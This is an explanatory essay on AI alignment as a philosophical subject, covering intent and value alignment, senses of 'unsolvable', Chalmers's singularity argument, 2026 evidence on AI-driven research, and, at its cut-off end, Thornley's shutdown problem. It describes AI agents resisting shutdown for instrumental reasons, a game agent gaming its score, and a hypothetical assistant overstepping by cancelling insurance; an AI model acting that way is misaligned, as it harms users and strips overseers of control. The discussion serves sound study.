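# AI alignment as a subject for philosophy, and whether it can be solved at all

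## What the two questions ask

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system's goals and behavior fit what people intend or what is good. Two questions about it often come up together. The first is whether alignment and the arrival of AI more capable than any person are proper subjects for philosophers. The second is whether alignment is impossible in principle. Neither question has a simple yes or no answer as it stands, because "alignment", "proper subject" and "impossible" each have several meanings, and an argument that works for one meaning can fail for another.

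### Alignment

Suppose a woman gives an AI assistant access to her bank account and asks it to cut her monthly bills. The assistant cancels her health insurance. Her bills are lower, but she had in mind the subscriptions she never uses and an overpriced phone contract. If the assistant had cut those costs instead, and checked with her before changing her insurance, it would have been "trying to do what you want it to do", which is how the researcher Paul Christiano described intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021). Because this definition only requires trying, an assistant that misreads a bank statement and cancels the wrong subscription is still intent aligned.

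Suppose the woman asks it to move half of her electricity bill onto a flatmate who never looks at the shared account. An intent-aligned assistant does so, but a value-aligned one refuses, because value alignment means acting on values that are right, or that people could justifiably accept, whatever the user wants. The word "alignment" on its own covers both kinds, which causes trouble. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the common description of the task as getting AI systems to act in accordance with "human intentions or values", but whether the flatmate is overcharged depends on which of the two the system follows. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers in the field, notes that researchers often do not specify what they mean by human values.

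Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things a system might align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and well informed, their interests, and moral values. The insurance case involves a gap between instructions and intentions, and the flatmate case involves one between intentions and values.

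Gabriel also divided the work in two, and most later writers have kept the division. The normative problem is which values or aims an AI system should have, and the technical problem is how to make a system have them. Whether the assistant ought to protect the flatmate is a normative question, while getting it to do so reliably, even when the user presents the request as routine bookkeeping, is a technical problem. Gabriel's example of a purely technical failure comes from the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Developers trained an agent to maximise its score, and it went round in circles, scoring well but never finishing the race. Nobody disagreed about what the agent ought to do, but the score was a poor measure of whether it was doing it.

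The technical problem has received most of the attention. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, say that the normative problem has received relatively little, and *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey of the field, found the same imbalance. The survey also warns that separating the two problems, though convenient, hides how much each depends on the other.

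Companies try to instil values in a modern AI model through training, rather than writing them in as rules. They first train the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, which makes it very capable but gives it no consistent way of behaving. In the most familiar method for shaping its behaviour, human raters, or other models working from written principles, compare possible answers, and the developers use reinforcement learning (training by a numerical reward) to push the model towards the kind the raters prefer. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the result. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) points out that much of this work assumes a machine aligned with people's preferences is thereby aligned with their values. When training ends, the developers have a very large set of numbers and a record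 of how the model behaved when they tested it.

Systems made in this way are already very capable. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Alpöge found it with Claude, a model made by the company Anthropic. The proof is in a language that lets a computer check every step, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Earlier that month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate because, as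 METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. AI systems are also worse at judgment than at calculation. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in other METR tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

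Superintelligence would be AI far more capable than the most capable human across nearly all intellectual tasks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers later developed this reasoning into a careful argument. Good added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Much of that worry about control has since shifted to alignment because, as the encyclopedia entry explains, controlling a superintelligence once it is running looks very hard, so most of the discussion concerns how to give it suitable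 values beforehand.

### A legitimate philosophical topic

*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the debate about alignment as "haunted by some sense" that the problem is not merely scientific. Judging whether that sense is right requires saying what would make it right, and there are at least three possibilities.

In the first sense of "legitimate", the topic must contain questions that observation alone cannot settle. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, used a related test: something is a problem for AI ethics only if people do not readily know the right thing to do. By this test, killing with AI is not in itself a problem, but whether it is ever permissible is. Questions about how to bring about an agreed outcome are technical. The test excludes many questions, but not knowing the answer is too weak a mark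 of philosophy. Nobody knows whether a new drug works until the trial is over, for example, but the trial can settle it. A philosophical question in this sense has to stay open after the data are in. Gabriel thinks some alignment questions do, because of the distinction between facts and values. A survey could establish that nine people in ten would want the assistant to protect the flatmate, and they could still be mistaken. Questions about concepts may also stay open, such as what it takes for a computer program to be "trying" to do anything.

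A second sense is that philosophers' methods help. People usually take these methods to be drawing distinctions, finding unstated premises and testing principles against awkward cases. The usefulness of these methods does not follow from the first sense. For example, observation cannot prove the Riemann hypothesis, but a proof would require mathematics, not a special contribution from philosophers. Anyone who claims that philosophy is useful for alignment should therefore give an example of a confusion it has removed or a choice it has improved.

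The third sense concerns priorities. A topic may raise real philosophical questions and be open to philosophical methods, yet not matter enough to deserve the time. Whether it does depends on the stakes, the odds, and what else the same people could be working on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that even philosophers who reject the case for extinction by AI should admit that they might be wrong, so discussing it can be justified at a very low probability. That seems enough to justify some discussion, but it doesn't establish how much. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, reports that many people in AI ethics complain that superintelligence distracts from the harms existing systems already do. This is also a complaint about priorities, and it could be entirely correct without making the questions about superintelligence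 any less philosophical.

### Four ways to be unsolvable

"Alignment is unsolvable" can mean any of four claims about superintelligence, ordered here by how much they would rule out, from most to least.

1. The existence claim: no aligned superintelligence is possible at all. Of all the systems that logic and physics allow, not one is both superintelligent and aligned.
2. The construction claim: aligned systems are possible, but nobody can build one on purpose. Somebody might still hit on one by luck.
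3. The certification claim: nobody can know or prove that a given system is aligned, even if it is.
4. The general-test claim: no single procedure can judge every possible system correctly.

The existence claim is very hard to establish because a single possible example would refute it. The construction claim depends on the certification claim more than it may seem to. If people could recognise an aligned system, they could in principle keep producing candidates until one passed, so anyone who holds that deliberate construction is impossible must also explain why that search would fail. The certification claim does not depend on the construction claim in this way, since people can build something that works without being able to prove that it does.

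The general-test claim is the easiest to misread, and the slip lies in the order of two small words. Compare:

- For *every* procedure there is *some* system that it gets wrong.
- There is *some* system that *every* procedure gets wrong.

Only the first is the general-test claim. Every doctor has misdiagnosed some patient, but it does not follow that they have all misdiagnosed the same patient, still less that they will all misdiagnose the one now in the waiting room. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computers can determine about programs, has the same form as the first claim.

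The ranking is by how much each claim rules out, and a claim does not always entail the next one. If the existence claim were true, a procedure that answered "not aligned" for every superintelligence would always be right, so the general-test claim would be false for superintelligences.

Each of the four can also concern intent alignment or value alignment, and the answers may differ. Dale and Saad discuss an argument that natural selection shaped people's values without tracking moral truth, so that nobody can make even a reasonable guess at the correct ones. They write that this would make the alignment problem intractable, but they call the standing of such arguments extremely controversial. Even a sound version would undermine only attempts to give the woman's assistant the right values, and the assistant could still try to do what she wants.

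Two milder readings are also common. Some people who call alignment unsolvable mean that nobody can achieve it *with certainty*, because the evidence that a system is aligned might become very strong but would never amount to proof. This is weaker than the certification claim, since people know many things of which they are not certain. Others mean *not in time*: a solution exists and researchers would eventually find it, but superintelligence arrives first. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's estimate as a reason to shorten their forecasts. They now think it likely that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather keep them than its whole human research staff. If they are right, an alignment method that needs twenty more years of work is too late, though not impossible.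 A slowdown could give researchers time to finish that method, but it would not help if a theorem showed that alignment was impossible.

"Solved" is also ambiguous. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in the journal version of the survey on value alignment, define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. The forum essay *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* compares hoping to solve alignment to expecting a single paper to solve geopolitical stability. If someone thinks of alignment this way, "it cannot be solved" may mean only that the work never ends, which is also true of medicine and of keeping the peace.

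Comparing AI to a road bridge helps separate these readings. The comparison shows which claims can be true together, but it isn't evidence about AI, because steel is far more predictable than a trained model. Safe bridges exist, so the existence claim is false of them, and engineers build them on purpose, so the construction claim is false too. Yet no engineer can prove beyond all doubt that a particular bridge will stand, because it may have a crack too fine for the instruments to detect or may one day carry a load that nobody foresaw. The certification claim is therefore true of every bridge if certification means that kind of proof, but false if it means knowledge based on good evidence. The "not in time" claim is true of any bridge that opens after the flood in which it was needed.

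The general-test claim holds even for bridges, if the designs can be odd enough. If a computer program controls a bridge's dampers, whether the bridge stays up can depend on what the program eventually does. No procedure can work that out for every possible program, so none can correctly judge every possible bridge. This doesn't trouble engineers, because they never set out to judge every possible bridge. They start from a specification, an exact statement of the behaviour the structure must show, such as the weight it must carry and the wind it must withstand. Then they choose a design simple enough to calculate whether it will meet that specification, and add a margin for what they may have missed.

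## The argument that superhuman AI deserves philosophers' attention

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, gave an argument for taking superintelligence seriously that other philosophers could check. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) starts from I. J. Good's reasoning about machines that design ever better machines, a process that Good called an "intelligence explosion" and Chalmers calls a singularity. Good had held a version of the idea since at least 1959, when he predicted in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

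By 2010 academics had written very little about superhuman AI. Most of the discussion took place on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, an independent organisation. Chalmers guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavour" had put academics off. This explains why his paper broke the idea into premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Awret (2012), in the *Introduction* to a journal symposium on the paper, credits him with the first detailed philosophical analysis of the subject.

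### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Equivalence premise: AI will exist before long, absent defeaters.
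2. Extension premise: if AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification premise: if AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. Conclusion: absent defeaters, AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. These are generous limits. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

In the clause "absent defeaters", Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. If the word covered anything that prevents superintelligence, the argument would be trivial. Defeaters include a nuclear war that destroys the laboratories, a worldwide ban, and a machine that could design its successor but prefers not to. If machines at some level cannot design anything better, the amplification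 premise is false, but this does not count as a defeater because the capacity is missing. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines would choose not to go on. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that their government would not block the technology, since a foreign power might then get it first.

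His main support for the equivalence premise is the emulation argument. The human brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to natural laws. People will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. An emulated brain would be AI. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI.

Several well-known thinkers reject some step of Chalmers's argument. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computational machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that his argument does not require the AI to be a conventional computer. If the brain relies on unusual quantum processes, as Penrose believes, engineers might build something that relies on them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave just like the person it emulates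 and still have no mind. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he avoids the dispute by stipulating that "intelligence" refers only to behaviour and dispositions to behave. A vaccine or weapon designed by a machine has the same effect whether or not the machine understands any biology. However, a conclusion about behaviour leaves open whether a superintelligence would be conscious, and so whether people could wrong it.

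One objection remains after both replies, that human behaviour may depend partly on something nonphysical that nobody can emulate or recreate. Chalmers is sympathetic to some nonphysical accounts of consciousness, but he sees little evidence for one that strong. He concedes the matter isn't entirely settled.

Chalmers also argues from evolution that because a process with no foresight produced human intelligence, people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how hard it is to produce lives on a planet where it did, so we can infer little about the difficulty from human existence alone. In response, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

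The extension premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if improving it is easy and yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, because, as he notes, getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, since copying a brain more accurately doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. Machine learning looks much more promising, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or let the system learn for longer.

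Chalmers bases the amplification premise on what he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The size of the eventual gain depends heavily on this thesis. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence grows more than a hundredfold over 49 generations. If instead the gain halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5, and so on, intelligence keeps rising but never exceeds its starting level by more than about 21 per cent. Both sequences begin with the same 10 per cent step, so we could not tell from a single generation that improves on its designers which sequence we were in.

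A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody of Good's argument that shows the same dependence. A superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, yet nobody expects one. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers suggests that we may be unable to train a superteacher at all, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, because human brains have limited capacity. Designing machines may be different, but showing this requires evidence about machines, which Good's argument does not provide.

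### Two reasons for attention

Chalmers gives a practical and a philosophical reason for studying superhuman AI. The practical reason is that an intelligence explosion would be among the most important events in the planet's history. It might end disease and poverty, or wipe out the human race. Even a small chance of one makes it worth asking what form it could take and whether people can influence it.

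Superhuman AI is of philosophical interest because it raises old, hard questions in a new setting. One is whether greater intelligence brings better values, or whether a highly intelligent machine could have any values at all, good or bad. Another is whether a dying woman would survive if a computer ran an exact emulation of her brain. These questions would be interesting even if superintelligence were certain never to arrive, just as philosophers have learned a good deal about personal identity from imaginary teleporters.

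But the philosophical reason doesn't make this topic urgent, or show that it deserves time more than any other interesting topic. The urgency comes from the practical reason, which depends on probability.

Suppose someone gives each premise a probability of 80 per cent, where the figure for extension is the chance of AI+ if AI exists, and the figure for amplification is the chance of AI++ if AI+ exists. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so a person who finds every step quite likely should think the conclusion only about as likely as not. This assumes that no defeater intervenes, such as a war, a ban or a change of mind. If there is an even chance that one does, the figure falls to about 26 per cent.

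A sceptic who keeps 80 per cent each for equivalence and extension but gives amplification only 2 per cent gets a much lower figure, about 1.3 per cent before allowing for defeaters. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers writes that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. Two of the commentators had objected that other topics mattered more. The AI researcher Drew McDermott named environmental catastrophe and nuclear war, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett named people's dependence on the internet. Chalmers answers that a hundred people thinking about superintelligence would leave thousands for the internet and millions for the environment.

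The value of those hundred people's work depends on how likely a singularity is. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one singularity in ten would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, and that the group's work would reduce this danger by one part in ten thousand. If the chance of a singularity is 1 per cent, the expected loss is eight million lives, and the group can expect to save eight hundred of them. That is eight lives per person, which is a good use of a career. If the chance is one in a billion, the whole group can expect to save less than a ten-thousandth of one life, and its members should do other work.

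That collapse matters because many people suspect that arguments from stakes can justify anything by appealing to a tiny probability of a huge outcome. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand it over. You don't believe him, but you can't be absolutely certain he is lying, and if you still hesitate he can always promise more lives. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people think something has gone wrong if you hand over the wallet.

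The 1 per cent version of Chalmers's argument differs from the mugging in several ways. People buy insurance against less likely dangers, and the calculation above counted only people alive today. The probability also depends on premises that evidence can support or weaken, whereas the stranger's story can't be checked. The argument does become a mugging if someone accepts the one-in-a-billion figure and then makes the expected loss large again by counting trillions of possible future people. A defender of the practical reason does better to argue about the probability.

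Another weak point in the practical reason is its assumption that thinking about the problem will help. Chalmers admits that it might not, but says nobody can judge that without first doing a good deal of thinking. This seems right for early work, but it would be a poor reason to continue after many rounds of work had achieved nothing.

### Undefined terms and unlikely growth

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in New York and harshly criticized him for not defining AI, AI+ or AI++, for leaving the defeaters unclassified, and for expecting his audience to disprove his claims when it was his job to support them. The published paper does define the three levels, sort the defeaters, and argue for each premise. Pigliucci's more serious worry is that "intelligence" may not name a single quantity that people have more of than mice. If it doesn't, it makes no sense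 to talk about a machine with far more of it than people.

Chalmers has a version of the argument that avoids the word "intelligence". It requires a capacity, such as programming ability, that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with even more. It also requires that another capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, rise along with the first. Pigliucci knew of this version and thought it hopelessly unspecified. It is abstract, but it makes the dispute easier to settle, because researchers can measure programming ability without agreeing on what intelligence is. It also makes clear that abilities grouped under "intelligence" might not grow together. A machine's programming ability might explode while its wisdom hardly changed, and Chalmers accepts that nobody can take such correlations for granted.

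The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers points out that if it succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore allows only scales that fit people's ordinary judgments about who or what is more intelligent.

The symposium on Chalmers's paper produced 26 commentaries. By his rough count, four wholeheartedly endorsed the claim that a singularity is likely, about eleven were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical and about seven rejected it. He thought only three of those seven had engaged with the argument in detail. One of the three, by the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, used the theory of computation to argue that AI could never lead to AI++, because ordinary computers belong to a certain class of machine and no computer in that class can create one in a higher class. Chalmers replied that mice,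 apes and Einstein differ enormously in intelligence even if they all belong to the same class, so confining machines to one class does not limit their intelligence within it.

McDermott, another of the three, objected that a series of ever smaller improvements can converge on a limit. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum size for each improvement. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether every generation can manage an improvement of that size. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the key issue and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had focused on it. Awret, in the introduction, gives the commentators a little more credit, mentioning that the AI researcher Igor Aleksander had suggested that design ability might show diminishing returns.

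The philosopher David Thorstad eventually made the attack that Chalmers had wanted. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he grants that machines may approach human intelligence but questions whether their intelligence would then grow explosively, as the hypothesis requires (Thorstad 2022). He argues that this claim needs strong evidence because sustained explosive growth would be extraordinary, and he gives reasons to expect growth to slow.

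One problem is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States; by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent far more money and hired far more people for research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that using AIs as researchers would not solve this, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them.

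Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast and the last tenth cannot speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Physical limits on energy, materials and component size may slow progress too. Lastly, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows as fast as hardware improves. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought at best linear gains in playing strength.

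Thorstad also finds the evidence for proportionality weak. Chalmers had observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

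These criticisms of the Turing example are convincing. The case against growth is less decisive against Chalmers than against some of his allies, because Thorstad mainly targets growth so fast that intelligence heads towards infinity within a finite time, which Chalmers's argument doesn't require. On Thorstad's own figures, a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years, well within the decades that Chalmers allows. The amplification premise would fail if returns diminished quickly enough to stop growth early, as in the sequence that never gets past 21 per cent. Thorstad makes this more plausible, but evidence from drugs and transistors can't establish it for AI research.

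### The premises in 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be "surprised if there were human-level AI within the next three decades", although he thought it somewhat more likely than not before 2100. He believed that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, and that nobody had come close.

Sixteen years later, the equivalence premise needs much less argument. If behaviour is the measure, a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Claude did in November 2026, is far better at mathematics than the average person. The proof is also some evidence for AI+ in mathematics, but Alpöge and Claude found it together, so it doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

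Models still do worse than people at some tasks, such as scoring philosophical arguments. If human-level AI means matching people at every task, it hasn't arrived, but the equivalence premise allows centuries for the gaps to close. Progress has come through machine learning, one of several possible routes Chalmers listed, and brain emulation has played no part in it.

METR's time horizons bear on the extension premise. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, is doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the best public models reached up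 to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

The estimates are noisy, but people who study them closely have still been surprised by the speed of progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January, when the leading model's horizon was about five hours, that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of about twelve hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours.

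This is what one would expect if machine learning is an extendible method. It also answers Thorstad, who had challenged believers in a singularity to produce a measure of performance that kept rising exponentially and said that none had. Time horizons are such a measure, but they run into the problem of scales. A model with a 20-hour horizon isn't obviously twice as intelligent as one with a 10-hour horizon. If each doubling counts as an equal step in intelligence, the same data show steady growth and no explosion.

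Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers can train these models most easily on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. The evidence for the extension premise is therefore strong for tasks with checkable answers, but weaker for the kinds of judgment Chalmers had in mind when he doubted that wisdom would increase with the ability to calculate.

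Evidence for the amplification premise has to come from inside the companies, where AI now helps to make the next AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that the model did most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into types. Claude then studied how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded how much of the work AI did. None of the work was fully autonomous, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of it.

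The proportionality thesis concerns what each improvement in AI adds to the next one. Claude's share of the work doesn't measure this, even if Claude graded its own contribution fairly. A company could give a quarter of its research to a model that did it exactly as well as the staff had, and the next model would be no better as a result.

METR's assessment of Anthropic comes closer to measuring that. It found that progress was running at about twice its earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the change. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as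 Fast* (2026), METR says the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less finely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR also found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns so far, a point Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI without people). This finding bears directly on Thorstad's argument and counts somewhat against it, but by his own arithmetic it cannot count for very much. If a process has become twice as fast, at least half of its work can be sped up, but a process that will never become more than ten times as fast could look exactly the same at this stage. The evidence covers more of the curve than Turing's one success, but still only a short stretch of it.

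In *Updates from METR report*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2026) makes the remaining uncertainty more precise by describing the process as a loop. More capable AI does more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks METR's findings make the step from capability to labour look much stronger than before. The findings also count against economists who had argued that extra labour would achieve little unless computing power accelerated to match, since labour grew faster and progress sped up anyway. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Davidson concludes that the evidence "could go either way" on whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating.

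Davidson adds that even without an intelligence explosion, fully automating AI research would make progress two or three times faster, and he doubts that the world could cope. If he is right, the practical reason for philosophers to study superhuman AI holds even if the amplification premise is false. An AI+ that never became AI++ would still be better than any person at tasks that governments, armies and hospitals rely on, and somebody would have to decide what aims to give it.

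## Philosophical problems inside alignment

Choosing an AI system's aims raises questions that philosophers were asking long before there were computers. Whether philosophers can help answer them is easier to judge by looking at particular problems than in general. Three problems have led to detailed work: what to align a system with, how to build an agent that won't interfere with its off button, and what happens when a system encounters an argument against the values its makers gave it.

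### Alignment with what?

Suppose a man tells his AI assistant to get him the cheapest ticket for Saturday's football match. What the assistant does depends on which of Gabriel's six alignment targets its developers chose.

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Buys a child's ticket, the cheapest on sale, and the stewards turn him away |
| Expressed intentions | Buys the cheapest adult ticket, behind a pillar |
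| Revealed preferences | Buys a hospitality seat with free beer, which is what he usually ends up paying for |
| Informed preferences | Buys a ticket for the following week, because the striker he wants to see is injured and he hasn't heard |
| Interests | Buys a dearer seat beside his old friends, whose company he has badly needed since his wife died |
| Values | Buys nothing until he finds someone else to mind his sister's small children, as he promised to do on Saturday |

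Only the child's ticket is clearly a mistake. Each of the other five answers has some merit, and the developers could record everything the man has ever said or done and still not know which is right.

Gabriel goes through the targets in this order and finds fault with each. A person's intentions may be malicious or rest on false beliefs. Revealed preferences are hard to identify, because many aims would explain the same behaviour. The man's hospitality seats might show a taste for beer, a taste for padded chairs, or a habit of booking after the ordinary seats have gone. Revealed preferences are also a poor guide to what anyone ought to do. Addicts reveal a preference for what is ruining them, and people who have had hard lives often learn to want very little, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors but not the malice,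 since on David Hume's view a well-informed and perfectly logical person can have any aim. Interests are a flawed target too, because stealing can be in a person's interest.

Gabriel favours the remaining target, values, partly because a moral principle can combine several of the others. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they like unless they would harm somebody else. An assistant that followed it would buy the man whatever seat he wanted, but would not help him leave small children on their own.

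These distinctions matter only if they change what people do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for value alignment, although developers still rely on them heavily, for instance by treating a click as a sign of what a person wants. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes that values are the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else, and researchers can ask people about these criteria. If an interviewer asked the man what he looks for in an afternoon at the football, "being with my friends" would probably count as a value and "a low price" would not.

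Gabriel doubts what he calls the simple thesis, the hope that engineers can first learn how to give a system any values and then load the right ones later. Reinforcement learning pushes a system towards the highest total reward, which suits moral theories that tell people to maximise something, such as happiness. It is less clear how to use it to instil respect for rights, which forbid some acts however much good they would do. A developer's choice of training method may therefore make some moral theories easier to build in than others. This worry seems weaker for today's models than for the game-playing agents of 2020, because a grader working from written principles can penalise a broken promise however much good it did. But a system trained this way may still learn to commit a small breach for a large enough reward elsewhere.

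A developer who decides to align AI with values must still decide whose values to use. Gabriel argues that it would be a mistake to build in the true moral theory, even if somebody found it. Following the political philosopher John Rawls, he holds that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how to live, and that evidence and argument will not reliably settle the disagreement. Building one moral doctrine into powerful AI would therefore mean imposing it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people with different values could all accept as fair.

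Gabriel considers three ways of finding principles for AI that people with different moral beliefs could accept. One is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Rights not to suffer violence have wide support but leave most decisions open, while rights to food or health care give more guidance but have less support. Another is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which asks what rules people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe and might want it to give the most benefit to the people who are worst off. The third is to combine people's views by voting or some other procedure. This approach is limited by Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of mild conditions.

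The argument rests on the moral premise that people are free and equal. Somebody who believes that the true morality requires obedience to a religious authority has no reason to accept it, so the appeal to fairness is not neutral between moral views. It still requires much less agreement than a complete moral theory would. The argument also has less force where a system can affect only its user. Dale and Saad suggest that there may be nothing wrong with aligning such a personal assistant with its owner's preferences, whereas a system that could shape humanity's whole future should not follow one person's whims.

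### An agent that leaves its off button alone

Developers may choose a good goal for a system and still fail to make the system pursue it, in which case they will want to switch it off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A chess program meets the first two requirements because it has no information about the button. But many goals are easier to achieve by staying on (Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"), so an agent that knows about the button and can act in the world may have a reason to interfere with it.

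Thornley turned this remark into theorems. To say that an agent prefers one thing to another is, for his purposes, only to say that it acts as if it does. He supposes that an agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it, and that the agent meets six conditions:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is on offer.
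2. Its preferences are transitive: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
3. It thinks at least one step ahead.
4. If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of getting A instead of B.
5. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it does not mind how probability is divided between them.
6. It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tampered with the button.

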